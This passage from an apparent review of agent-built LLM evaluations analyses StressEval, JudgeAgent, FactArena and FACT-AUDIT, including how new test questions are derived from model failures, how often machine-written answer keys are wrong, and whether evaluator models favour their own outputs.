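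## How can new tests be built from a model's earlier answers?

SEA and AutoBencher use a model's wrong answers to choose which subject to test next, but they don't try to identify why an answer was wrong. Suppose a model answers that a phone plan at $120 a year costs more per month than one at $12 a month. A similarity search would return more material about phone plans, although the error probably came from converting units. FACT-AUDIT's Prober is meant to learn from such mistakes, but its prompt template leaves out the model's answers.

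### From a failure to a diagnosis

*STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that a model got wrong to build new ones that should be hard for the same reason. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on 4,100 questions from existing datasets, each based on Wikipedia passages, a table or a list of facts from a knowledge graph. It got 449 of them (11%) wrong. For each failure, an analyst agent, also GPT-5.2, receives the question, the source, the correct answer and the model's reply, and fills in a "difficulty card". The card records the step where the reasoning broke down (the bottleneck) and the feature of the question that caused the breakdown (the trigger).

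In one of their examples, the model is asked which of two plans is cheaper per month. The table gives one price per month and the other per year, and the model compares the two numbers directly. The bottleneck is converting the prices to the same period, and the trigger is the mix of monthly and yearly prices.

StressEval then writes new cases in one of two ways. If the source lacked a fact that the model needed, StressEval builds the new question on that fact. For example, the source lacks the maximum channel bandwidth of Wi-Fi 7, which is 320 MHz, and a model fails to give it. StressEval turns the question and answer into a single statement, picks a second fact from the original source and writes a question that needs both. If the source gave 160 MHz as the maximum for Wi-Fi 6, StressEval might ask how many times wider the channels of Wi-Fi 7 can be. The source still lacks the Wi-Fi 7 figure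 because StressEval doesn't change it.

If the source contained everything the model needed, StressEval writes a new question with the same difficulty about an invented world, so the model can't answer from memory. GPT-5.2 first outlines the evidence the question requires, the step that went wrong before, a tempting wrong answer and a short solution. The price question might become a table of two fictional plans, P1 at $12 a month and P2 at $120 a year. A model that skips the conversion would choose P1 as the cheaper plan, although P2 costs $10 a month.

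Two reviewer agents must then approve each case. One checks that the question is answerable in the intended way. The answer must depend on the missing fact in the first type, and the invented source must support it in the second. The other agent tries to solve the case and checks that the difficulty on the card is present. The approved cases make up Dynamic-OneEval, a set of 1,929 questions, or about four for each original failure. Three human annotators, who seem to have read 50 cases of each type, judged 98.5% answerable as intended, 99.7% unambiguous and 93.8% faithful to their cards.

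### How much harder are the new questions?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Dynamic-OneEval for the two types of case, "missing fact" and "reasoning". There are no missing-fact cases for tables.

| Model | Text, missing fact | Text, reasoning | Graph, missing fact | Graph, reasoning | Table, reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 46.4 |
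| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.2 | 23.7 | 13.9 | 53.4 | 80.9 | 37.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 17.9 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 50.7 | 74.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 10.0 | 49.6 | 73.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.7 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.4 | 21.1 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 44.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7 | 21.6 | 13.0 | 50.7 | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 32.9 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 28.1 |
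| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 55.0 | 50.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 24.7 |

GPT-5.2's score fell from about 89% on the original questions to 34.3%. Chen and colleagues report large drops for the other models too, but readers can't calculate them because they don't give those models' scores on the original questions.

Even GPT-5.2's drop is partly a result of how the new cases were chosen. It scored 89% on all 4,100 original questions, but the new cases are based only on the 11% it failed. Its score on those was zero by definition, so getting a third of the new cases right is an improvement. Either many of the new cases don't test the weakness they were meant to test, or some of the original failures were one-off mistakes.

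The error analysis seems to make a difference. When Chen and colleagues left it out, DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the text questions rose from 14.8% to 68.9%, and annotators found only 48% of the cases faithful to the intended difficulty.

But some of the difficulty comes from the grading, which requires an answer to match the key exactly. For one invented text question, about what kind of platform a retired chancellor started, the key is a 13-word description copied from the source, so a correct paraphrase would fail. This may help explain why no model got above 28% on text reasoning while four got above 70% on tables, where the answers are usually a number or a name.

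A more serious problem is that the analyst treats the original answer key as correct. One of the original questions asks who leads the country that circulates the Korean yen, and the answer in the key is Kim Jong-un. The graph lists the Korean yen as a former currency of North Korea and also links it to the Empire of Japan. GPT-5.2 replied that the leader wasn't specified, which is a defensible answer. The analyst still diagnosed "path confusion", and StressEval wrote a new case to reproduce it. In the new case, Country_A formerly used Currency_X and Country_B uses it now. The question asks who leads the country that circulates Currency_X, but the answer in the key is the leader of Country_A, so a model that reads the facts correctly will be marked wrong.

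An analyst that has to explain a failure will report a reasoning error even when there was none. It would be safer to let it return a third diagnosis, "the answer key is wrong", and to discard those cases.

### An interview that adjusts its difficulty

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, model their test on a job interview that follows a written exam. The target model first answers three questions from an existing benchmark. An interviewer agent, running on GPT-4.1, then asks up to three new questions on related subjects, each easy, medium or hard depending on the results so far. With $e$, $m$ and $h$ correct answers to easy, medium and hard questions, out of $N$ questions asked, the interviewer computes

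$$\text{average score} = \frac{e + 1.5m + 2h}{N}$$

The next question is hard if the average is above 1, easy if it is 0.5 or less, and medium otherwise. Benchmark questions with no difficulty label count as medium. A model that gets two of three such questions right therefore has an average of 1.0, and its next question is medium. If the model gets that question right, the average rises to 1.125 and the next question is hard. If it then misses the hard question, the average falls to 0.9 and the next question is medium again.

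The interviewer draws on a graph of terms that occur together in reference texts, such as medical textbooks. It starts from a term in the benchmark questions, moves from one linked term to the next, and collects a passage at each step. In one example, GLM-4-Flash, a small model from Zhipu AI, missed a question about a closed abdominal injury. The graph led to passages on splenic rupture and duodenal injury, and the model then failed every question that combined a duodenal injury with a closed abdominal injury.

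In JudgeAgent's published pseudocode, the target model's earlier answers determine only how hard the next question is. That question's topic depends on the benchmark questions and a partly random walk through the graph. JudgeAgent therefore adapts less than the word "interview" suggests, because a human interviewer would also follow up on the candidate's answers.

### Does the feedback improve the target model?

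At the end of each interview, GPT-4.1 writes advice about the gaps it has found, without giving the correct answers. Shi and colleagues tested the advice by adding it to the prompt and asking the same benchmark questions again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the advice was added. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MultiHop-RAG contains questions about news from late 2023. The target model answers both sets without reference texts. In QuALITY, it reads a long text and answers questions about it.

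| Target model | MedQA | MultiHop-RAG | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 91.7 → 96.4 | 63.7 → 70.1 | 87.8 → 88.8 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 80.1 → 92.8 | 51.3 → 65.9 | 73.5 → 76.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 → 92.4 | 68.9 → 75.6 | 89.1 → 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 → 94.6 | 62.3 → 71.8 | 93.8 → 96.4 |

Every model improved, but only while it had access to the advice; Shi and colleagues didn't retrain any model on it. The agent that wrote the advice had also seen the target model's answers to the same questions. GPT-4.1 gained seven points on MedQA when the interviewer that wrote the advice was also GPT-4.1. That interviewer can't have had more medical knowledge than the target, so the gain must have come from the reference texts, information about which answers were wrong, or a second try.

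The interview accounts for only part of the improvement. When the agent wrote its advice from the benchmark answers alone, GLM-4-Flash still gained 6.4 points on MedQA, compared with 12.7 after a full interview. GPT-4.1 gained 4.9 instead of 7.5, and Qwen3 gained 1.3 instead of 4.7. The new questions were clearly useful, but adjusting their difficulty to the target model hardly mattered for the two stronger models. Without that adjustment, their gains fell by only about half a point, while GLM-4-Flash's fell by about three.

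The best evidence that the advice identifies real gaps comes from a separate test that paired each question with advice written for other questions sharing a medical term with it. GPT-4.1 gained 5.6 points, compared with 6.9 from advice written for the question itself, and GLM-4-Flash gained 7.1, compared with 9.1. Advice that simply gave away answers wouldn't have helped so much with other questions.

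Huang and colleagues offer better evidence of lasting improvement. They trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found, and both improved on other error-prone questions while their scores on general benchmarks held steady. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples, and larger training sets produced slightly worse results, perhaps because they contained too many failures of the same kind.

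Contamination also had little effect on scores on JudgeAgent's new questions. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained three small models on the benchmark questions, which raised their MultiHop-RAG scores by 33 to 43 points. On the interview questions JudgeAgent derived from the same benchmark, the models' scores rose or fell by no more than about six points.

### Testing the steps before the verdict

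StressEval and JudgeAgent grade only final answers. FactArena, which Lin and colleagues presented in January 2026, also has the target model work through the steps that lead to a fact-checking verdict. The model first splits a claim into smaller ones. It then receives the title and snippet of the top Google result for the claim and lists the relevant facts. Finally, it decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim and explains why. Because every target model gets its evidence from the same search, FactArena tests how well a model uses a snippet, but not whether it can search.

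The first two steps have no single correct output, so FactArena compares models in pairs. Four judge models read two anonymous sets of work on the same claim and choose the better one at each step and overall. For reference, they have a list of sub-claims that the judges have merged from several models' attempts, along with material from Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues convert about 13,000 such judgments into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the chance that the first one wins is

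$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Sixteen models were rated on claims from two fixed datasets. The table shows eight of these models, with the share of correct verdicts in the last column.

| Model | Splitting the claim | Evidence | Helpfulness of explanation | Overall rating | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1295 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1142 | 1128 | 55.1% |
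| o4-mini | 1081 | 1130 | 1094 | 1108 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1085 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1018 | 1033 | 1044 | 1042 | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 973 | 949 | 953 | 949 | 44.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 922 | 920 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 940 | 908 | 905 | 905 | 34.7% |

The overall ranking differs considerably from a ranking by correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correct verdicts but came fourth overall, and based on the ratings, it would be expected to lose to o3 about 80% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick fell from fifth to twelfth, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from a tie for ninth to second. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not fully measure how well a model checks facts.

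The order changes because the judges' opinion of the work replaces a count of correct verdicts, not because the earlier steps are rated too. Ranking all 16 models only by how helpful their explanations are gives exactly the same order as the overall rating. The ratings for the separate steps may agree so closely because a judge assesses every step of both models' work in a single reply, so a good impression of one step can influence the other ratings. Having different judges assess each step would show whether the steps measure different skills.

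The judges' opinion may not be the better measure. Five human experts assessed 100 of the comparisons, and the judges' joint vote agreed with them 75% of the time. Without the reference material, agreement was 69%.

The verdicts also have problems. With two possible labels, guessing would get about half right, yet Claude Sonnet 4 scored 34.7%. The likely reason is a rule in the prompt that the target model must reject a claim if any part of it lacks support. A model that follows this rule strictly will reject many true claims. In one published case, a model rejected the claim that Denton is an industrial town in North West England, because the search snippet didn't mention industry and placed the town only in Greater Manchester, England.

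### Making claims harder

FactArena changes a claim only if every model tested on it gives the right verdict, which happened with 85 of the 400 original claims. A rewriting agent running on o4-mini first reverses the claim's meaning, making a true claim false or a false one true. Average accuracy on these claims fell from 100% to 68%. If all the models are still right, the agent reads the judges' criticisms and rewrites the claim to exploit the weaknesses they mention. Accuracy fell more slowly in later rounds.

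A rewrite should keep the meaning of the previous version, and therefore its verdict, but some don't. One claim began as a true statement that the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel had been voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993. The reversed version falsely denied that he ever received this recognition in the early 1990s. The next version affirmed both awards and added that people still debate whether those years were the peak of his career, but FactArena still labelled it false. o3 was therefore marked wrong for accepting the claim. GPT-4o rejected it because one of its sub-claims, about family ties and career choices in sport, had no evidence, even though career choices weren't part of the claim.

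Lin and colleagues suggest that models whose ratings rose on the rewritten claims are more robust, and that falling ratings may indicate contamination. The ratings are relative, though, so some models must fall when others rise. With labels like the one in the Schmeichel case, a fall could also mean a model read the claim correctly.

### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning?

StressEval comes closest to separating these two causes, but its "missing fact" category mostly shows what the source lacked. One original question asks for the brother of the composer of "Thought Of You". The graph lists Justin Bieber as the composer and includes Jaxon Bieber, but not the fact that they are brothers. GPT-5.2 answered that the brother couldn't be determined. It may well have known who he was and still answered this way, because its instructions were to use the information in the graph. The new question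 asks for the sibling of the person who is male and was born in Canada, and the expected answer is Justin Bieber.

That might explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on these graph questions than the older Qwen2.5-72B. A model fails them if it doesn't go beyond its evidence, or if it takes into account how many people fit the description.

Other new cases can be answered without the missing fact. GPT-5.2 had failed to state that Orson Welles filmed *The Trial* in Europe, and the new question is who wrote the novel the film is based on. A model can answer "Franz Kafka" without the filming location. A simple way to check whether a model lacks a fact would be to ask for it on its own, with no source. A model that gives 320 MHz for Wi-Fi 7 but fails the longer question doesn't lack the fact.

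An invented world removes the help of memory, but a failure there still has more than one explanation. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, point out that the reasoning may be too hard, or the model may be missing background knowledge that it normally leans on. They therefore wrote matching documents and questions about a real and an invented world. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The reasoning is the same in both worlds, so the difference in scores measures how much the model gains from knowing the real one:

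$$\text{knowledge advantage} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

If a model correctly answers 70% of the real questions and 45% of the invented ones, familiarity adds 25 points to its score. If it scores 45% on both, remembering real names and facts isn't helping, and the difficulty probably lies in the reasoning. Gu and colleagues found that giving models access to the documents reduced the advantage of familiarity in some cases but didn't eliminate it.

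StressEval has no such pairs. In its closest experiment, Chen and colleagues left out the invented sources. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on reasoning questions then rose from 13.9% to 59.7% for text, but only from 50.3% to 54.5% for tables. Memory may matter much more for text, but the two sets contained different questions, so one may have been easier.

Groups of failures are easier to interpret than single ones. ProbeLLM has a language model describe each error, then groups failures by both description and subject. For failures at the edge of a group, it also finds the most similar question that the target model got right. If a model fails when one price is monthly and the other yearly, but succeeds when both are monthly, the conversion is probably the cause.

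### One model's failures as a test for others

Every case in Dynamic-OneEval comes from a failure by GPT-5.2, yet the other nine models also scored low, between 24.7% and 46.4%. The models therefore probably share some weaknesses, although faulty questions would also lower every model's score. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024. Such a small lead is much less surprising on a test built from GPT-5.2's mistakes than it would be on an ordinary test.

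The models also fail in different ways, which can't be seen from an average score. On cases where a model tends to identify only some of the relevant people or things before reasoning about them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15%. Cases where a model is likely to focus on a distracting detail were hard for all the models.

Weaknesses seem to carry over better between versions of the same model. Huang and colleagues compared the failures of successive GPT and Mistral models and found that some groups of failures persisted, while others had shrunk in the newer models to narrow specialities such as hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics. A developer could therefore reuse one version's failures to check whether the next version has fixed them. The same questions are a reasonable starting point for testing a rival's model, but the search would then need to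 build on that model's own mistakes.

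## How reliable are the questions and answer keys that agents write?

An audit records a failure when the target model's answer disagrees with the answer key. The failure is real only if the key is right, and in most of the audits described so far, a language model wrote the key. If the target model is right about something the auditor got wrong, the audit counts the correct answer as a failure. Researchers can estimate how often keys are wrong by having people check a sample of cases.

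### The human check of FACT-AUDIT

Lin and colleagues asked three professional fact-checking annotators to review 600 samples, 200 from each category of claim, drawn from the audits of all the target models. Agreement in the table is the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators.

| What the annotators judged | Met the standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario suits a fact-checking test | 98.86% | 0.810 |
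| The claim is worth checking | 97.17% | 0.795 |
| The evidence passages are all true | 87.00% | 0.619 |
| The simulated thread helps to check the claim | 81.83% | 0.581 |
| The reference answer is reasonable and correct | 90.33% | 0.762 |
| The grade and comment are acceptable | 89.02% | 0.658 |

Lin and colleagues take the 90.33% as a sign of good quality. It would be a good result for many uses of a language model, but an answer key has to meet a higher standard. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

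The annotators agreed more often than the kappa values might suggest. Because most reference answers passed, a kappa of 0.762 means two annotators gave the same judgment about 96% of the time. They agreed less often on the threads, about 88% of the time, which makes sense because usefulness is more a matter of opinion.

Lin and colleagues don't describe how the annotators looked up the facts, and they don't give separate results for closed-book cases, where the key comes from GPT-4o's memory. A separate audit of GPT-4o with only closed-book claims gives a hint of how reliable those keys are. GPT-4o failed 23.05% of the cases, including 16.67% where its verdict was correct but poorly justified. That leaves about 6.4% where its verdict differed from a key that GPT-4o had also written, so at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong.

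### Why the evidence is a weak point

Under the strict standard for evidence, a single false passage made a whole set fail. 13% of the sets contained a false passage, although the agents were supposed to be quoting an encyclopedia. If each set had four passages with independent errors, only about 3% of individual passages would be false.

The errors probably occur because the agent writes its "word for word" quotations from memory and the Quality Inspector's Wikipedia search is too coarse to catch mistakes. A search for bamboo will find an article on bamboo whether or not the article contains the quoted growth rate. GPT-4o then examines the passages using its own knowledge, so a false memory can pass both checks.

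False evidence can also corrupt the answer key. Suppose a claim correctly says that the Treaty of Versailles took effect in 1920, but an invented passage gives the year as 1919. The agents writing the reference answer may follow the passage and label the claim Non-Factual. A target model that answers correctly from memory then fails the question.

Lin and colleagues list document lookup as future work. A much simpler fix would be to download the article and have a program check that it contains the quoted sentence.

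### How many failures could come from the key?

The annotators found faults in about 9.7% of FACT-AUDIT's reference answers. If every faulty answer led to a failing grade, a model that never made a mistake would still have a failure rate of about 9.7%, compared with the 12.02% reported for GPT-4o.

That doesn't mean four-fifths of GPT-4o's failures were false alarms. The 9.7% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and it may not apply equally to every audit. The calculation also assumes the worst at each step:

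- Every faulty reference answer has the wrong verdict. Some probably had the right verdict and a weak explanation, which a good response could survive.
- The Evaluator always sides with the reference answer. It usually will, since its prompt calls this a "high-quality reference response", but it may sometimes notice the mistake.
- The target model never shares the key's mistake. A real model sometimes will, and then the faulty key hides an error instead of inventing one. This is especially likely when GPT-4o is the target, because GPT-4o also wrote the key.

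The true effect is therefore likely to be well below 9.7 points. Some evidence comes from PubHealthBench, a set of 8,090 multiple-choice questions that a Llama model wrote from British government health guidance. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) report in *Healthy LLMs?* that experts found 5.5% of a random 800 questions ambiguous or invalid, yet models still chose the official answer to about 60% of the invalid ones. Most of those questions had a second option that was as good as the official answer, so a model had a fair chance of choosing the official one. If 60% of FACT-AUDIT's faulty keys were equally harmless, a perfect model's failure rate would be just under 4%. This is a rough guide, because a wrong verdict in FACT-AUDIT is a different kind of fault from a question with two equally good options.

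The damage also depends on how good the target model is. Let $e$ be the share of faulty keys and $w$ how often the model fails when the key is sound. If every faulty key produces a failure, then

$$\text{share of failures caused by the key} = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,w}$$

With $e$ at 9.7%, faulty keys cause about 18% of the recorded failures for a weak model that fails half of the sound cases, and about 68% for a strong model that fails 5% of them. Today's models would write better keys than GPT-4o did, but the models under test have improved too. If the rates of faulty keys and genuine failures both fell to 2%, half of the recorded failures would still be false.

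### Why adaptation can magnify the problem

Because an adaptive audit follows up on apparent failures, a faulty key can attract more questions like it.

Suppose the writing agent often confuses the date a treaty was signed with the date it took effect, so half of its answer keys about treaties are wrong. The first round has 100 questions, ten of them about treaties. The target model answers every treaty question correctly but is marked wrong on five of the ten. If that is its worst result for any subject, the agents might devote 40 of the next 100 questions to treaties, and 20 of those would have wrong keys. Questions with wrong treaty keys would then have risen from 5% of the first round to 20% of the second, and the audit would wrongly report that the model is weak on treaties.

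This happens only when the auditor's mistakes cluster. If the wrong key was a random error, most follow-up questions will have correct keys, the model will pass them, and a sensible search will move on. SEA, for example, drops leads that don't produce more failures. FACT-AUDIT's Prober must change topic each time, which helps somewhat, but the Appraiser can still build a new scenario on misgraded cases. StressEval seems most exposed because its analyst looks for a reasoning error behind every failure, as it did with the question about the Korean yen.

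Nobody seems to have measured how much adaptation raises the share of faulty keys. Lin and colleagues could measure this with their existing 600 samples by comparing seed cases with later ones, and passes with failures.

Research on fixed tests shows that faulty items are more common among those that models fail. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build WikiProfile, a benchmark of about 2,200 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Human reviewers rejected 43 (18%) of the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question. They found errors in three (6%) of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong.

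Two smaller checks had similar results. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) audited 50 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A model's answers had been marked correct on 25 of them and wrong on the other 25. Three questions had wrong reference answers, all among the 25 marked wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sorts questions into tiers by how hard models find them. When the researchers corrected the answers to five questions in the hardest tier, all five dropped two tiers because models had already been giving the right answers.

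### What SEA's perfect score covered

SEA did far better than FACT-AUDIT in its human check. All 1,000 answers that the students reviewed matched their source paragraphs, which is good evidence that GPT-4o can copy an answer out of a paragraph correctly. Song and colleagues call this result consistent with AutoBencher's, although crowd workers had found errors in 3% to 7% of AutoBencher's answers.

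An answer that matches the paragraph can still be false, because Wikipedia contains mistakes. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to check 700 random facts from English Wikipedia for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. People confirmed contradictions for 23 of the facts (3.3%), and the agent may have missed others. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A question written from that table would have passed SEA's check.

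A fact counted in the 3.3% may itself be correct, since the mistake may be in the statement it contradicts. But the contradictions often matter for a factuality test. In Semnani and colleagues' larger collection, more than half were numerical, and many of those were dates or other numbers that differed by one. A model that had learned the correct date from one article would be marked wrong on a question written from the other.

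The students' check also didn't establish whether the questions were clear. The students could easily overlook missing context because they had the paragraph each question was based on, which the target model doesn't see. For example, the SEA question about Mimi Cherono Ng'ok's photographs may have more than one right answer, since a series can appear in several exhibitions, though the four options make this less of a problem.

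*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives an example from an Icelandic question set. One question asks for the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, but the source article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and doesn't mention Sigurjón. The expected answer, taken from the article, names Salvör's parents instead.

Song and colleagues would have learned more by having the students check the missed questions on which GPT-4o did little better than chance even when given the text.

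### Error rates in other question sets

Machine-written questions vary widely in quality. Dynamic-KGQA, which a language model generated from a knowledge graph, ranks lowest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, judged only 45% of a sample of 60 questions to be correct. One question asks which American actress is known for work in a film "where she also starred as an actor", and the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan. Their own dataset, KGQAGen-10k, was much more accurate.

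The table adds results from three other papers. *DisastQA* (2026) covers disaster management and reports the faults in a language model's drafts before people corrected them. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) reports two annotators' ratings of machine-written questions. The table includes *ListQA* (2026) for comparison because people wrote its questions.

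| Question set | Source | Items people reviewed | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-KGQA | Zhang and colleagues | 60 | 55% |
| DisastQA, raw drafts | *DisastQA* | not given | 15–20% factually wrong |
| FACT-AUDIT | Lin and colleagues | 600 | 9.7% of reference answers |
| GTSQA | *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* | 150 | about 8% with more than minor wording problems |
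| PubHealthBench | Harris and colleagues | 800 | 5.5% |
| KGQAGen-10k | Zhang and colleagues | 300 | 4% |
| WikiProfile | Calderon and colleagues | 237 of about 2,200 facts | at least 2% of all facts |
| ListQA, human-written | *ListQA* | 481 | 1.7% |

The reviewers used different standards, so small differences in the table mean little. The human-written set has the lowest error rate, but the best automatic methods come close. Crowd workers supplied the answers in WebQSP, yet Zhang and colleagues found only 52% of a sample from it correct. Whether the questions were checked seems to matter more than who wrote them.

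### What can be done about faulty keys?

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to check the language model's answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question in KGQAGen-10k, the model also writes a formal database query. A program runs the query and keeps the question only if the results match the proposed answer. This prevents invented answers, but it can't correct errors in Wikidata or clarify a vague question. It also works only for facts in a database, so it wouldn't help with the recent rumours in FACT-AUDIT.

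Vague questions are easier to catch if somebody tries to answer them without seeing the key. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many correct answers until the writer adds the director's name. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to answer each question this way using Google Search, and discarded any question for which it found several answers or asked for clarification. That removed 10.6% of the questions in the first batch.

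The search access is important. FACT-AUDIT's three copies of GPT-4o also answer independently, but they all rely on the same trained knowledge. Harris and colleagues had a Llama model check another Llama model's questions against the source text. The checker flagged about 8% of the drafts, but the experts still found 5.5% of the finished benchmark faulty.

A stricter approach is to discard questions that the reviewers dispute. In *iAGENTBENCH*, Dammu, Roosta and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge each question about current events. A majority of the judges had to approve a question, and any one of them could veto it for missing evidence or for having more than one answer. The researchers acknowledge that errors by the writing model and the judges can remain.

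Model reviewers may too often accept the answers they are supposed to check. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on pairs of sentences, one of which is meant to be grammatical. Native speakers didn't support the intended answer for 5.5% of the English pairs, but a panel of language models flagged only 1.7%. Individual models that had to choose between the sentences found 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. Judging grammar is different from checking facts against evidence, so these rates may not apply to factual questions, but it would be unwise to treat approval from three models as proof that an answer is correct.

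If a judge vetoes every question whose answer it believes is wrong, the audit loses some of its most useful questions, the ones that expose common misconceptions. Dammu and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the judges to use only the supplied evidence, not their own knowledge.

The most practical remedy is probably to have people review the failures, where faulty keys are most likely to be. In GPT-4o's audit, that would have meant reading 119 cases instead of 990. Reviewers would miss cases where the model and the key made the same mistake, so the corrected failure rate would be somewhat too low. Checking a small random sample of the passes would show roughly how much too low.

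Human review at the end of an audit can correct the score, but by then the agents may have spent half the audit pursuing a weakness that doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues plan to involve people in future versions of FACT-AUDIT. The best time would be between rounds, before a misgraded case can influence what the agents write next.

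## Do agents favour the model they run on?

FACT-AUDIT used GPT-4o for all five of its agents, and GPT-4o also ranked first among the 13 target models. Its average grade was 7.21, barely above Qwen2.5-72B's 7.17. Its failure rate was 12.0%, against 16.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a wider gap than chance alone would usually produce. On fake news, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better on both measures.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4o favoured itself, because it was one of the best models of 2024 and might also have come first in a fair test. Lin and colleagues could test this by repeating the audits with agents from another family, such as Qwen. If GPT-4o still beat Qwen2.5-72B, its lead would almost certainly be real, but if each model won under its own agents, the audits wouldn't show which was better. The experiment with human-written seeds doesn't rule out favouritism, because GPT-4o still wrote the follow-up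 cases and the reference answers, and graded the replies.

Self-bias can enter when a model writes the test or when it grades the answers. A model that writes a test may pick subjects on which it is accurate, phrase questions in a way that makes it more likely to answer correctly, or put a mistake in the answer key that it repeats when it is tested. A model that grades may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

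When FACT-AUDIT tests GPT-4o, the Evaluator compares two GPT-4o answers to the same prompt. In a separate audit in which every case came with evidence, GPT-4o's verdict differed from the reference answer in only about 1.8% of cases. That low rate may reflect GPT-4o's skill, or just its tendency to give the same answer to the same prompt.

### Writing and grading in translation tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured the two effects separately and together in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language pair. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The main tests were translations into English from Bemba, Luo, Kurdish and Aymara, which have relatively little training data.

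For each text, Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations by grade. If $\theta_{i,j}$ is model $i$'s average rank on the test that model $j$ wrote and graded, then with $n$ models

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{i,j}$$

Rank 1 is best, so a negative figure means that a model did better on its own test than on its rivals'. The table gives the average ranks for Bemba. (Tied translations apparently share the better rank.)

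| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Each model came first on its own test. Gemini's average rank was 1.00 on its own test and 1.61 on the other two, a bias of about −0.6.

The formula probably overstates how much agents favour the model they run on, because each rival's test also favours that rival. Suppose three equally good models always come first on their own tests and share second and third place on the others. Each has an average rank of 1 on its own test and 2.5 elsewhere, so the formula gives −1.5. But a fair test would give each model an average rank of 2, so the real advantage is one place.

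The next table shows the average bias across the four languages. When the models only wrote the texts, MetricX, a separate program that scores translations, did the grading.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded, using human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

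Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the test and from grading compound. When the model that wrote the test also graded, the bias grew for all three models, slightly for GPT-4.1 and about sixfold for Claude. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only graded. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that grading contributes more to the bias than writing does.

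The models wrote each text along with its translation, and any tendency to avoid sentences they couldn't translate can't be the main cause of the bias. Translations did score better when the models wrote both together. But when Xu and colleagues had the models write only the texts, for Bemba and Aymara, the bias was stronger in four of six comparisons.

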